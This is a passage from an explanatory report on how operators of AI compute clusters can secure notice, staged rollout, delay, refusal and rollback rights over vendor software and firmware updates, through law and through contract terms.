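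If this clause covers a product, the operator gets notice of an update and can delay or refuse it. The operator can probably also try the update on a few machines by opting out on the others. The clause doesn't give the operator a right to return to an earlier version.

Operators of AI clusters may benefit less than this suggests. The clause concerns updates that fix vulnerabilities in the product. A new detection rule doesn't fix a vulnerability in the security agent, so a vendor could argue that customers have no right to opt out of the agent's content updates. According to the act's preamble, the requirements on automatic updates also don't apply to products meant for professional networks, where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so makers of data-centre equipment may not have to offer the opt-out. A managed Kubernetes control plane probably falls outside the act altogether,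 because customers rent it as a service.

### Contract terms for the five questions

Where the law gives no right, a customer can ask for one in its contract. A term for each question might look like this:

| Question | Term to ask for | Who can probably get it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A fixed number of days' written notice of every change, and a shorter period for emergencies | Large renters; smaller customers get the vendor's standard notice |
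| Trying it on a subset | The customer names the machines that change first and the wait before the rest | Large renters of whole clusters; anyone whose product already has rings |
| Delay | The customer may postpone a change to a stated date, such as the end of a training run | Large renters; others only as far as the vendor's settings allow |
| Refusal | No change to listed versions without the customer's written consent | A few of the largest renters; anyone who buys software to run offline |
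| Reversal | The vendor keeps the previous version available and restores it within a stated time | Large customers, where the hardware accepts older versions |

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave contains versions of the notice and refusal terms, but Meta's has no such veto, so being a large customer isn't enough to get one. How much the provider wants the business that year may also matter.

Even the largest customer of a shared service is unlikely to get the right to refuse updates. A cloud provider can't easily keep one customer on last month's version of its login system while updating everyone else. That customer might do better to ask for advance notice or pay for a separate copy of the service.

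The contract should also define what counts as a change, to avoid a dispute like Delta's over which updates the customer has declined. The definition should explicitly list programs, detection rules, settings and firmware. If the product has to work offline, the contract should specify how long its licence and certificates will stay valid without contact with the vendor.

A contract with a supplier may also fail to cover that supplier's own suppliers. NIST's catalogue includes a control that requires a main contractor's security terms to appear in its subcontractors' contracts too. Without such a term, a developer might be able to veto its cloud provider's updates but not those of a company that maintains the provider's storage.

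A contract gives the customer a claim after an update causes a loss, but it can't block the update, and damages are often capped far below the loss. It is still worth having for layers that a renter can't block, such as firmware and power. Owing compensation for unannounced changes also gives the provider a reason to be careful.

The example firm, with 1,000 computers, will mostly have to accept standard terms. Its best chance is to ask each vendor the five questions before it signs and choose a product whose existing settings are satisfactory on those points. It could also buy through a larger group. MCNC, for example, probably has more influence with CrowdStrike than most of its clients would have alone.
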